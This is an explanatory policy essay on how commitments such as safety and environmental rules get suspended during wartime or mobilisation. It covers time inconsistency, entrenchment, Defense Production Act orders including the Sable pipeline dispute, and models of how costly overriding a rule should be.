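# Protecting policy commitments from suspension during wartime and emergency mobilisation

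## Why governments suspend commitments in wartime, and what entrenchment means

Governments at war, or rushing to build something they consider essential to the country, often set aside rules that protect land, workers, patients or the public. Constitutional lawyers study this under the law of emergency powers. Economists have asked why governments break promises they sincerely made, and political scientists have asked why some policies survive repeated attempts to undo them while others are undone at the first attempt. The problem has recently arisen in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and states have promised to test, limit or withhold systems because of their risks while competing to build more capable ones.

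Suppose a town council bans motor vehicles from driving through a park because children play there. The ban is a commitment because it is meant to hold even if the council later wants to break it. Then a war starts and the country mobilises, which means redirecting production and administration towards a war or another urgent national goal. The army asks to drive lorries through the park to a new depot. The council could repeal the ban, which would end it permanently. It could suspend the ban until the war is over, which would leave it on the books but without force. Or it could grant an exemption, which statutes often call a waiver, so that army lorries could cross the park while all other drivers still had to go round.

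If the council had foreseen this, it might have written into the town charter that only a two-thirds vote could open the park to traffic, or torn up the old roadway and planted trees. Either would be entrenchment, which means any arrangement that makes a commitment harder to undo than an ordinary decision.

### Why emergencies undo commitments

The lorries save half an hour a trip from the first morning, and the transport officer can count the extra loads. The harm from letting them in is harder to see. It might be a broken drain next winter or an accident that may never happen, and it falls on families who were not at the meeting. The officer's superiors judge him on tonnage delivered. The rule can be suspended without anyone being careless or wicked. Because the request is only for the duration of the war, nobody has to argue that children's safety has stopped mattering.

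Public mood also encourages suspension. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, the economic historian Robert Higgs (2009) describes normal politics as a logjam, in which almost every significant proposal has opponents strong enough to block it. In a crisis, this opposition gives way because frightened people demand that officials "do something", mostly without any definite idea of what, and trust them with far more discretion than usual. Officials then use whatever proposals are available, and many of these predate the crisis. Higgs's example is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which he calls mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long sought. Those who opposed a rule in peacetime may therefore already have a waiver drafted when an emergency comes.

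Suspending a commitment may still be justified. Posner's *Accommodating emergencies* sets out two positions on constitutional rules in wartime. On the "accommodation" view, courts should relax the rules because quick, concentrated executive action is worth more in an emergency, which justifies a higher risk of abuse. On the "strict enforcement" view, courts should apply the same rules as in peacetime, though outcomes may differ because ordinary legal tests already give weight to a pressing government interest. The US Constitution itself allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, in cases of rebellion or invasion. Anyone designing protection for a commitment has to allow for the possibility that the military need to suspend it may sometimes be real.

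### Time inconsistency

Better information might cure short-sightedness, but it would not cure what economists call time inconsistency, in which a plan is the best one available when a government makes it but not later, even though nothing unexpected has happened and nobody's goals have changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build levees. At each step, the government did what was best in the situation it faced.

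Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anybody may copy it, but if a government always allowed copying for this reason, there would soon be few new inventions. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the later government takes people's earlier decisions as given, whereas the best plan also accounts for how expectations of later policy affect those decisions. The two policies are the same only if later policy has no effect on earlier decisions, or if those decisions have no effect on the final result.

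Kydland and Prescott say the failure is "not due to myopia", since their policymaker weighs the whole future. It occurs because no mechanism makes him count the effect of his choice on decisions people made earlier, based on what they expected him to do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that this surprised economists because one expects trouble from a greedy despot or a society with conflicting goals, but here it arises among identical households.

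In wartime, a government that needs a farmer's land quickly may promise to return it later. Once it has the land, it has nothing more to gain from the promise, and keeping its word would mean giving up the land. If farmers expect the government to break its promise, the next farmer it asks will resist handing over land.

Kydland and Prescott assume a fixed and agreed goal, so their model leaves out another common case, in which a successor has different goals. Short-sightedness, time inconsistency and a change of goals call for different remedies. Delay and better evidence help against short-sightedness but do little against time inconsistency, because an official who thinks for longer reaches the same answer. Only a prohibition or a penalty will change that answer. A prohibition may also stop a successor with different goals, but the voters who chose that successor then have a fair complaint.

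The usual image for the remedy is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster used it for the title of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), his book on precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's own later choices. Such a restriction can allow for emergencies. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may demand the same conduct whatever happens ("no flood relief, period") or set a different response in advance for each circumstance. An emergency clause is a rule of the second kind. It states who may suspend a law, contract or treaty, when, and for how long. Ulysses could rely on his crew to keep him tied, but a government that binds itself usually keeps some power to release itself.

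### Formal and functional entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) divides the ways of holding a commitment in place into two kinds. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for making changes, such as a two-thirds vote requirement in a town charter or the supermajorities that Article V of the US Constitution requires for an amendment. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes a range of formal entrenchment from provisional to permanent, and notes that a legislature may try to entrench an ordinary law as well as a constitutional provision.

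Functional entrenchment leaves the rules of change alone but makes reversal difficult in practice. Levinson and Sachs's main example is Social Security, the US public pension programme. No special legal barrier protects it from repeal, but it gave older Americans, who had been neither very active in politics nor very powerful, a benefit to defend and the resources to organise, and they became a formidable lobby. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, boasting that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. Long-term contracts can also make reversal harder, because a government that changes course then has to pay. Another method is to move the decision to a body less exposed to the pressure. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition worried about climate change that gives wide powers to a sympathetic environmental agency before losing office. They also borrow a physical example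 from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in which a legislature that cannot pass an unrepealable ban on cycling in a park lays gravel on the paths. The trees on the old roadway are another example of functional entrenchment.

A policy can last without being entrenched. Laws against homicide endure because nearly everybody still wants them, and Levinson and Sachs admit that Social Security may have lasted for the same reason. Social Security is also an uncertain guide to wartime, because the pension lobby fended off cuts and repeal in ordinary politics, whereas a suspension is a smaller step and comes when people expect to make sacrifices.

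Formal protection can weaken even when the text stays the same, as courts and politicians have changed the meaning of the US Constitution a great deal without changing its words. James Madison worried that written rights could be just "parchment barriers". Levinson and Sachs conclude that legal entrenchment ultimately always depends on political support for the legal rule or for what it protects. Anyone designing a commitment therefore has reason not to rely on a clause whose loss no organised group would notice.

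### Why a legislature generally cannot bind its successor

Under the orthodox view in Britain and the United States, a legislature cannot entrench a commitment simply by passing a statute that declares itself unrepealable, or repealable only by a two-thirds vote. The British constitutional writer A. V. Dicey held that there is no law Parliament cannot change. The US Supreme Court applied the same idea in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), after Ohio's legislature had "permanently established" a county seat in one town and a later legislature moved it. The Court upheld the move because each legislature must be free to do whatever "present exigencies" require, which is close to the argument a war cabinet would make for suspending a commitment.

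The American rule against legislative entrenchment is not fully settled. Levinson and Sachs report that its constitutional source has never been clear and that legislatures have seldom tested it, and Posner and Vermeule have argued that it has no basis at all. A careful drafter would still assume that the rule holds, even against quite modest devices. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurring opinion that even a clause requiring later statutes to name the earlier one in order to override it should not bind.

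Most statutory devices therefore work by raising the override cost, meaning the time, votes, money, publicity or legal risk involved in suspending the commitment. Levinson and Sachs read the Gramm-Rudman Act, a 1980s US law meant to force a balanced budget, in this way. A later Congress could drop it by ordinary majority, but would have to do so openly, during a public argument about deficits. Government contracts are similar if, as the Supreme Court has strongly implied, the remedy for breach is limited to damages, because the government can then break a contract as long as it pays them.

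The rule protects only legislatures. A statute binds ministers and agencies until the legislature changes it, so they may have to ask the legislature before suspending a commitment. They can avoid this if the constitution or another statute lets them override the commitment. In a mobilisation they often have such powers, because legislatures pass broad enabling laws such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US President direct and support private production for national defence.

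### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

Suspensions are supposed to be temporary, but Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) gives a reason to doubt that they will be. He argues that government grows by a ratchet, expanding in a crisis and shrinking afterwards, but never all the way back to the size it would have reached on its earlier growth path. Some emergency agencies carry on under new names, some emergency laws stay in force, court rulings from the crisis become precedents, and the public gets used to the new arrangements. In Higgs's account, all this depends on the public already looking to government first when things go wrong.

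The main criticism is that the theory lacks a mechanism. Posner asks why emergency powers would rise but not fall, and why rational people would consent to them if they expected this. He thinks technology and demography explain the growth of executive power better than recurrent emergencies do, and he cites the rise of individual rights as a trend in the opposite direction.

Spending figures partly support Higgs. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looked at US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and each year's dependence on the last, only the First World War and the Depression still stood out, and both fell close to a general change in the growth rate early in the twentieth century. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024),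 in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, an unpublished working paper, report that federal taxes rose from 9.79% of GDP in 1941 to 17.3% in 1943 and were still 14.7% in 1946. They also confirm a ratchet in federal payments to households after cuts in defence spending, but it was strong only during economic booms.

These studies measure money, though, and failing to reinstate a safety rule costs the treasury almost nothing, so it would hardly show up in their data. The record of declared emergencies is more relevant. Becky Little writes for History.com that a US Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four in 1976 and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year. This gave each new emergency a sunset, a date on which a power or an exemption ends unless somebody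 renews it.

Presidents have renewed some national emergencies for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 as still in force. In September 2026 President Trump extended the emergency declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. The article quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions powers that developed alongside it: "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

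Her remark comes close to describing the mechanism that Posner found missing, at least for powers that one person can extend with a signature. It is reason enough for anyone designing a commitment not to count on a suspended rule coming back by itself, even though it doesn't establish that government as a whole grows by ratchet.

### The questions a designer has to answer

Anyone who has to protect a commitment, or to judge whether somebody else has managed it, can take the problem in this order.

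1. By what routes could someone suspend it, including routes that leave the text of the rule untouched?
2. How hard should suspension be, given that some emergencies will justify it?
3. What should the emergency clause say about the trigger, the decision-maker and the end date?
4. How can the agency that applies the rule hold to it when everyone around it is judged on output?
5. Would a contract, or a promise to restore what the government takes, hold better than a statute?
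6. What does a constitutional limit add, and will courts enforce it while the war is still going on?
7. Can a treaty stop a state from withdrawing once it is fighting?
8. How have AI companies' own safety commitments fared against competitors and military customers?
9. What would a law need to contain for such commitments to survive a capability race, in which companies or states compete to build more capable AI first?
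10. Which commitments can none of these devices protect?

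## Finding every route by which a commitment can be suspended

Even if a town's charter requires a two-thirds vote to lift a ban on vehicles in its park, the army's lorries may still get in. A minister may have power under a national statute to requisition the land, or the police may stop fining drivers. Protecting the ban therefore begins with an audit that works from the exact words of the rule, lists everyone who could stop it from operating, and notes how long each decision would take and who could challenge it before the damage was done.

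There are six routes to check. A legislature can repeal or amend the rule under emergency procedure. An official can use an exemption written into the rule. An official can also use a general waiver power in another statute. The government can issue a production order that displaces the rule. An agency can keep the rule but cut back the procedure that gives it effect, for instance by shortening an environmental review from a year to a fortnight. Finally, the enforcing body can announce that it will not enforce the rule.

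### Amendment at emergency speed

Emergency legislative procedure takes away most of the months that a rule's defenders would ordinarily have to organise. On 3 May 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up ammunition production, because Ukraine was firing shells faster than European factories could replace them. The European Parliament handled it under its urgent procedure, and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopted it on 20 July, eleven weeks after the proposal. The Commission's text had included derogations (exemptions) from labour and environmental rules, and trade unions objected to loosening the limits on working time.

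In June 2025 the Commission raised the same issues again with its Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package of proposals that included a 60-day limit for deciding permits for defence projects and more room for defence exemptions from chemicals law. People who defend a rule against one defence bill should expect to have to defend it against the next one too, at a time they don't choose.

### Exemptions and waivers

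An exemption written into the rule is the easiest route to find, because it appears in the statute's text. The Endangered Species Act has one, which the US government has used for oil and gas work in the Gulf. The Defense Production Act (DPA) has another, which releases the President from the Act's own spending controls. Section 303 lets the President subsidise companies or buy from them to expand their capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that he must normally first determine that certain conditions exist and notify Congress of the shortfall, and that spending above $50 million requires an act of Congress. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a single presidential determination in October 2026 invoked the power by declaring petroleum production and refining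 essential to national defence, and also waived the section's requirements.

General waiver powers are harder to find because they are not written into the rules they override. Section 102(c) of the REAL ID Act of 2005, a law mostly about identity documents, is among the widest in American law. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement if the Secretary alone judges this necessary to build border barriers and roads quickly. The waiver takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. In April 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff used it to waive more than thirty laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, along roughly 470 miles of the Mexican border. Opponents can sue only on constitutional grounds and only within 60 days. If they lose, their only recourse is to petition the Supreme Court.

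Someone who read only the Endangered Species Act would miss any power in another statute to suspend it. The search has to cover other statutes, especially any that open with the words "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

### Shortened procedure and non-enforcement

On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency. That April the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that cut the usual time for an environmental assessment from up to a year to about 14 days, and for a full environmental impact statement from two years to about 28 days. In May the department finished its review of Utah's Velvet-Wood uranium mine in 11 days. The legal duty to assess environmental effects remained, but a neighbour worried about groundwater had less than two weeks to find a hydrologist and a lawyer.

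Shorter deadlines for opponents can also become permanent. Senate negotiators from both parties unveiled a permitting bill on 30 September 2026. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), it would give opponents 150 days to challenge a project under the main environmental statutes and limit who may bring certain challenges. An auditor should record the time allowed for review and for lawsuits as part of the rule, because changing either can make the rule ineffective.

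A regulator can suspend a commitment in practice without changing any procedure, by not enforcing it. On 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a memo that it did not expect to seek penalties when companies missed routine pollution monitoring, testing and reporting, provided the EPA agreed that the pandemic was the cause. The EPA backdated the policy to 13 March and at first gave no end date, but ended it on 31 August. Every emission limit stayed in force throughout, but a regulator that has excused monitoring has few ways to know whether a factory is keeping to its limit.

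An agency's decision not to enforce a rule is hard to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review such decisions. The best protection is to let someone other than the agency enforce the rule as well. Several American environmental statutes let private citizens sue a polluter directly, and the EPA could not take that right away with its memo.

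### How the Defense Production Act works

Production orders can be issued under the DPA, which gives the President several powers that people often confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the three titles that remain of the original seven.

Title I covers priorities and allocations. When the government puts a priority rating on an order, the company must accept it and fill it ahead of its other work. The rulebook that agencies use most, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, has two ratings. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The company must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If a factory has promised a water company 1,000 pumps for June and the army then places a rated order for 1,000, the army gets its pumps in June and the water company waits.

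An allocation goes further. The government directs how a company uses its materials, services or facilities, for instance by reserving part of a plant. The President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship to civilians.

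The water company in the example may want damages for its late pumps, but section 707 blocks the claim. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This is fair to the factory, which had no choice. The section does not mention injunctions, however, so on its wording a court could still order a company to stop. It also does not guarantee reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange wanted the government to repay what they had spent on settling with veterans. The Supreme Court treated section 707 as a defence against liability and refused to read a promise of reimbursement into it.

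Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. This money can sustain a project that a rule would otherwise have ended, even though it does not override the rule. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, a long-stalled gas line into New York that state officials there have opposed.

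Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 707 and a power to form voluntary agreements among competing companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits. A 2026 presidential memo allowed such agreements among weapons makers during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

The Act reaches beyond heavy industry. Pentagon officials threatened in 2026 to use it against the AI company Anthropic, for example.

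### Sunset and renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The 1990–91 lapse covered the entire Gulf War. Priority orders continued even though the sunset had taken effect, because President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order in January 1991 that relied on other statutes, including the Selective Service Act, which governs conscription.

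Four sections never expire: the liability shield in section 707, the voluntary agreements in section 708, the review of foreign investments in section 721, and section 104, which limits what the President may do under Title I without further authority from Congress. Because section 707 stays in force, a company that complied with an order in the last week before a lapse would keep its protection from liability afterwards.

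Congress renewed the Act beyond 30 September 2026, but only until 11 December. The extension is one sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between a food-aid programme and the fees for chemical regulation. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended. By early December the White House budget office was asking for another stopgap until 31 March 2027, as Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports. A sunset ought to force a debate about the power, but when the renewal is part of a bill that keeps the government open, a legislator who wants that debate has to risk a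 shutdown.

A fuller debate may come with the DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026. The bill would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. It would also delete "or appropriate" from the President's power to require whatever he deems "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, and make the use of Title I conditional on a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

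The Congressional Research Service thinks these conditions could narrow the President's discretion, though perhaps only slightly. The reported text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the emergency condition in the subsection on controlling the civilian market, so a court might not apply it to ordinary priority orders. Even if it did apply, presidents have dozens of declared emergencies to choose from, some decades old. The bill's one-year limit on controlling civilian distribution is a firmer check, though the President could extend it by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress.

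The same section of the bill would create a new route to suspension by allowing agencies to "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies or critical minerals under the priorities system. A lobbyist for a safety rule who welcomed the emergency condition and read no further would miss this clause, which is the one most likely to suspend the rule. Under Title III, the bill would remove the President's power to waive the checks in section 303, but it would also abolish the requirement for an act of Congress above the spending threshold.

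### The Sable pipeline order

Courts disagree about whether a production order displaces other laws. They have ruled both ways in the dispute over an oil pipeline in Santa Barbara County, California.

An oil pipeline burst near Refugio State Beach in 2015, causing one of California's worst oil spills. In 2016 the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), transferred its authority over the line to California's State Fire Marshal. A 2020 consent decree (a settlement with the force of a court order) gave the Fire Marshal the final say over any restart. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026) reports that Sable Offshore, the Houston company that now owns the line, applied to restart it and the Fire Marshal refused in October 2025. The state's rules would in effect have required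 repairs wherever corrosion reached 30%, while Sable said it had repaired everything at 40% or more. Sable, which had a $750 million debt falling due, accused the state of unfairly changing its requirements.

California had other protections. In July 2025, a state judge, Donna Geck, had issued an injunction that barred any restart until Sable had every approval and had given ten court days' notice. The notice period was meant to let opponents sue before oil moved (KEYT, *Judge upholds stop to Sable Offshore's oil restart plans*, 2026). The state also owned the part of the route that ran through Gaviota State Park, where the pipeline's easement had expired in 2016.

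In late December 2025 PHMSA announced that it was taking back jurisdiction, and it soon issued Sable an emergency permit. Geck kept her injunction in place, holding in February that Sable still needed the Fire Marshal's waiver. On 13 March 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the DPA to direct Sable to restore operations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) justifies the order by arguing that California's policies had left American forces dependent on foreign oil. Sable started pumping immediately, according to a press release from the order's opponents carried by the Santa Barbara Independent, *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline* (2026).

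California sued, arguing among other things that the administration had not given enough facts to justify using the Act. Its supporters added that the order identified neither an existing contract to prioritise nor a defence need for this oil. *Carbajal, Whitehouse, Padilla, Schiff Lead Colleagues in Filing Amicus Brief* (Santa Barbara Independent, 2026) describes a brief in which members of Congress pointed out that Sable produces crude oil, while the armed forces use finished fuel. The deeper objection is that Title I only changes the order in which contracts are filled. On this view, the government can use it to make a factory supply the army's pumps before a water company's, but not to exempt the factory from fire safety rules.

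Two judges have read the Act in roughly that way. Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026) reports that Geck refused in April to lift her injunction, writing that nothing "permits a party subject to a [Defense Production Act] order to violate other laws". She relied on older cases about companies the government had compelled to supply Agent Orange, according to the Santa Barbara News-Press. In July a federal judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed Sable's separate suit against the county over permits. According to Morgan Lewis' *Feds gain ground in energy permit turf war with states*, she found that Sable had shown no existing contracts that would have to give way to prioritised ones, so it could not claim that the permit denials stopped it from complying with the order.

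Another federal judge in the same district, Stephen Wilson, ruled the other way on 19 August. He held that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the onshore pipeline. The Los Angeles Times article *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026) reports that he also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for breaking the consent decree. Sable was selling about 38,000 barrels a day in July, so one day's sales would cover the fine at any price above $40 a barrel.

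Wilson kept all the decree's safety conditions and changed only their enforcer, from the Fire Marshal to PHMSA. California still receives reports twice a year and may return to court if it finds a breach. He described this as a balance between energy security and ecology. But the Fire Marshal and Sable had disagreed about how much corrosion was tolerable, and the outcome of such a dispute depends heavily on who judges it. Law360's *Feds' Latest Permit For Calif. Pipeline Challenged At 9th Circ* reports that within weeks environmental groups were challenging a new PHMSA permit that they said waived key safety requirements.

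The narrower reading of the Act fits its words better, since Title I describes preferring some contracts over others, but the broader reading has kept the oil flowing. California's case against the order, supported by twenty other states, has reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government argues there that no court may review the order. *Feds Swiped State Power For Calif. Pipeline, 9th Circ. Told* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in November California and environmental groups also asked the Ninth Circuit to block the federal approval of the restart plan.

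### The glyphosate and phosphorus order

The Sable order targeted a rule directly, but an order that President Trump signed in February 2026 may work through the liability shield instead. It gave the Agriculture Secretary the Act's priority powers over elemental phosphorus and over herbicides based on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, and it invoked section 707 for domestic producers who comply. People who say that glyphosate gave them cancer have brought tens of thousands of claims against Roundup's manufacturer, and the United States relies partly on such lawsuits to regulate product safety.

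It is unclear how much the order protects producers. Section 707 covers acts that result from compliance, and a company that was already making and selling the herbicide would have trouble showing that it did so because of the order, especially for injuries from before 2026. The protection would be stronger if the government placed specific orders that dictated what the company made. When a rule depends on the threat of damages, an auditor should therefore check for grants of immunity as well as waivers, although an immunity clause may never mention the rule.

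### A worked audit

The pipeline suits a complete audit because officials tried nearly every route for suspending a commitment on it. The rule audited here comes from the 2020 consent decree, which bars any oil from moving until the State Fire Marshal approves. In the table, a change to the decree counts as an amendment.

| Route | Decision-maker | Delay | Available challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the decree | Federal district judge | Months; Wilson changed it in August 2026 | Appeal to the Ninth Circuit |
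| Exemption in the rule | State Fire Marshal, by state waiver | About a month from application to refusal in 2025 | Ten court days' notice before restart, under Geck's injunction |
| Waiver power elsewhere | PHMSA, by federal permit | Short; the emergency permit came soon after PHMSA took jurisdiction | Petition to the Ninth Circuit |
| Production order | Energy Secretary, under the DPA | None; pumping began at once | Suit in federal court, though the government denies that courts may review the order |
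| Shortened procedure | Federal agencies reviewing the offshore restart | A compressed timetable | Suit under environmental review law |
| Non-enforcement | PHMSA, as enforcer since August 2026 | None | California can return to Wilson's court |

The shortened procedure applied to the offshore platforms that feed the pipeline, so it could not by itself remove the need for the Fire Marshal's approval. It still matters, because each review finished early removes an obstacle to the whole project. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Produce Sable Pipeline Correspondence* reports that a court found environmental groups had shown "bad faith" by the agencies in fast-tracking the assessments.

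The Energy Secretary never had to use the exemption route, whose safeguards look excellent on paper. Only a safety official with no stake in the oil could grant an exemption, and opponents had guaranteed time to sue. The Secretary's order instead took effect on the day he chose, and the ten days' notice that Geck had required gave nobody a chance to stop it. Five months passed before Wilson ruled. By then the pipeline was operating, and the judge had a running business to weigh against the decree.

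A designer should therefore judge the rule by its weakest row, usually the one with a short delay and a slow or doubtful challenge. California could not have fixed that row by drafting a better decree, because the fix is a clause in the DPA, which only Congress can add. The clause would state that an order under Title I does not excuse anyone from health, safety or environmental law.

The table also goes out of date. In September 2026, another executive order extended the Act's energy powers to the Interior Secretary, adding another person who could sign the next order. *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues* (Fernandez, 2026) notes that the executive order did not mention Sable, issue any permit or override any state law.

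## Deciding how hard suspension should be

After finding the ways officials could suspend a commitment, a designer has to decide how hard those ways should be to use. The town that banned vehicles from its park has three options. It could make the ban absolute, so that no lorry may enter however badly the war is going, as some treaties forbid torture even in wartime. It could leave the council free to lift the ban whenever it likes. Or it could let the council lift the ban only after meeting a requirement, such as winning a two-thirds vote, publishing its reasons or paying the families who live nearby.

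Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, a World Bank working paper on currency policy, tie the strength of a commitment to how much policymakers would lose by breaking it. All three options fit on this scale. Under free discretion policymakers lose nothing by overriding the commitment, and under an absolute ban they would lose too much ever to do so. The researchers add that this potential loss is a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments, so a designer who insists on a very large loss may get no commitment at all.

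### A worked example

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, a minister can suspend a safety rule in an emergency. Suspension brings a benefit, *b*, that varies between emergencies, and a long-run loss, *L*, that is always 100. The minister counts only 40% of the loss, because most of it will fall on other people after he has left office. The public wants him to suspend the rule only when *b* is above 100, but if nothing restrains him, he suspends it whenever *b* is above 40.

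If suspending the rule also costs the minister 60, he suspends it only when *b* is above 40 + 60 = 100. The right override cost equals the part of the loss that he would otherwise ignore.

The value of each device depends on how often extreme need arises. Suppose *b* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 150. With no device, the minister suspends the rule wrongly when *b* is between 40 and 100, or in 60 of 150 emergencies. The public loses 100 − *b* each time, or 30 on average, so the expected loss is 60/150 × 30 = 12 per emergency. An absolute ban makes the opposite mistake of blocking a justified suspension when *b* is between 100 and 150, or in 50 of 150 emergencies. The average loss each time is 25, so the expected loss is 50/150 × 25 = 8.3 per emergency, which makes the ban better than free discretion in this example.

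If *b* can range from 0 to 200, the ban becomes much worse than free discretion. The ban now loses 100/200 × 50 = 25, while free discretion loses 60/200 × 30 = 9.

| Device | Minister suspends when | Expected loss, *b* up to 150 | Expected loss, *b* up to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *b* is above 40 | 12 | 9 |
| Override cost of 30 | *b* is above 70 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Override cost of 60 | *b* is above 100 | 0 | 0 |
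| Override cost of 90 | *b* is above 130 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Absolute ban | Never | 8.3 | 25 |

The ban and free discretion do equally badly when the greatest possible benefit of suspension is 160. The ban does better when that maximum is lower or when the harm is large enough. If *L* is 200 and *b* never exceeds 200, no emergency justifies suspension, so the ban loses nothing, while a minister who counts 40% of the harm loses 36 per emergency. A ban therefore beats discretion only where extreme need is rare or the harm is very large. Irreversible harm is often very large because the loss continues every year after the emergency ends.

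The minister's bias also matters. If he counted 80% of the original loss of 100, the loss from free discretion would be only 1.3 per emergency with *b* up to 150, far less than under the ban. Much of the disagreement about emergency powers stems from different beliefs about this percentage.

Nobody will know the percentage exactly, but the middle rows of the table show that a rough guess is good enough. An override cost 30 too high or too low still does much better than either extreme, and any cost between 10 and 110 does better than both, for either range of *b*.

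### Overruling a central banker

The economist Susanne Lohmann set out the best-known model of an override that carries a penalty in 1992. A government wants low inflation, but it will later be tempted to let prices rise to boost employment. It can guard against this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little to protect output during a severe economic shock.

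Lohmann's solution is to let the government overrule the banker, but only by incurring a penalty that it sets in advance. People then form their expectations of inflation, the shock arrives, and the banker chooses a policy, which the government either accepts or overrides. After a small shock, the penalty exceeds what the government would gain by overriding, so the banker chooses the policy she thinks best. After a large one, she knows that the government would overrule her preferred policy, so she gives way just enough that overriding is not worthwhile. The best penalty is above zero but not prohibitive, and with it the government does better than with a banker whom nobody can overrule.

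New Zealand and Britain have similar arrangements. New Zealand's government can override its Reserve Bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances. Critics of the model object that no government can choose a banker's preferences precisely. The table suggests, however, that approximate choices would still bring most of the benefit.

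In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the central banker, because she gives way first. An auditor who looked only for formal overrides would find none and might conclude that the policy had never been relaxed. A safety inspector who knows that the minister can overrule her could give way in the same manner. The auditor should therefore compare what the inspector allowed during the emergency with what she allowed before it.

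### When only the government knows how bad things are

Everybody in Lohmann's model can see the shock, but in a war the minister may be the only person who knows how many shells the army has left. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask what rule is best when the person under it has private information and is biased. Their main example is somebody saving for old age, but they also apply the result to a government that always wants to spend more than its citizens would like.

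The citizens' welfare is θU(*g*) + W(*c*), where *g* is public spending, *c* is private consumption, U and W give the value of each, and θ is the need for public spending, which only the government observes. The government instead maximises (θ/β)U(*g*) + W(*c*), where β is below 1 and a smaller β means a stronger bias towards public spending. The citizens cannot pay the government to report θ honestly and can only decide beforehand which levels of spending to allow.

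Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always caps spending. Whether the government should be completely free below the cap depends on how likely different levels of need are. Complete freedom is best only if (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the cap binds, with F(θ) being the probability that need is no greater than θ and f(θ) the corresponding density. Many common distributions meet this condition. Where it fails, the citizens can do better by also forbidding some levels of spending below the cap.

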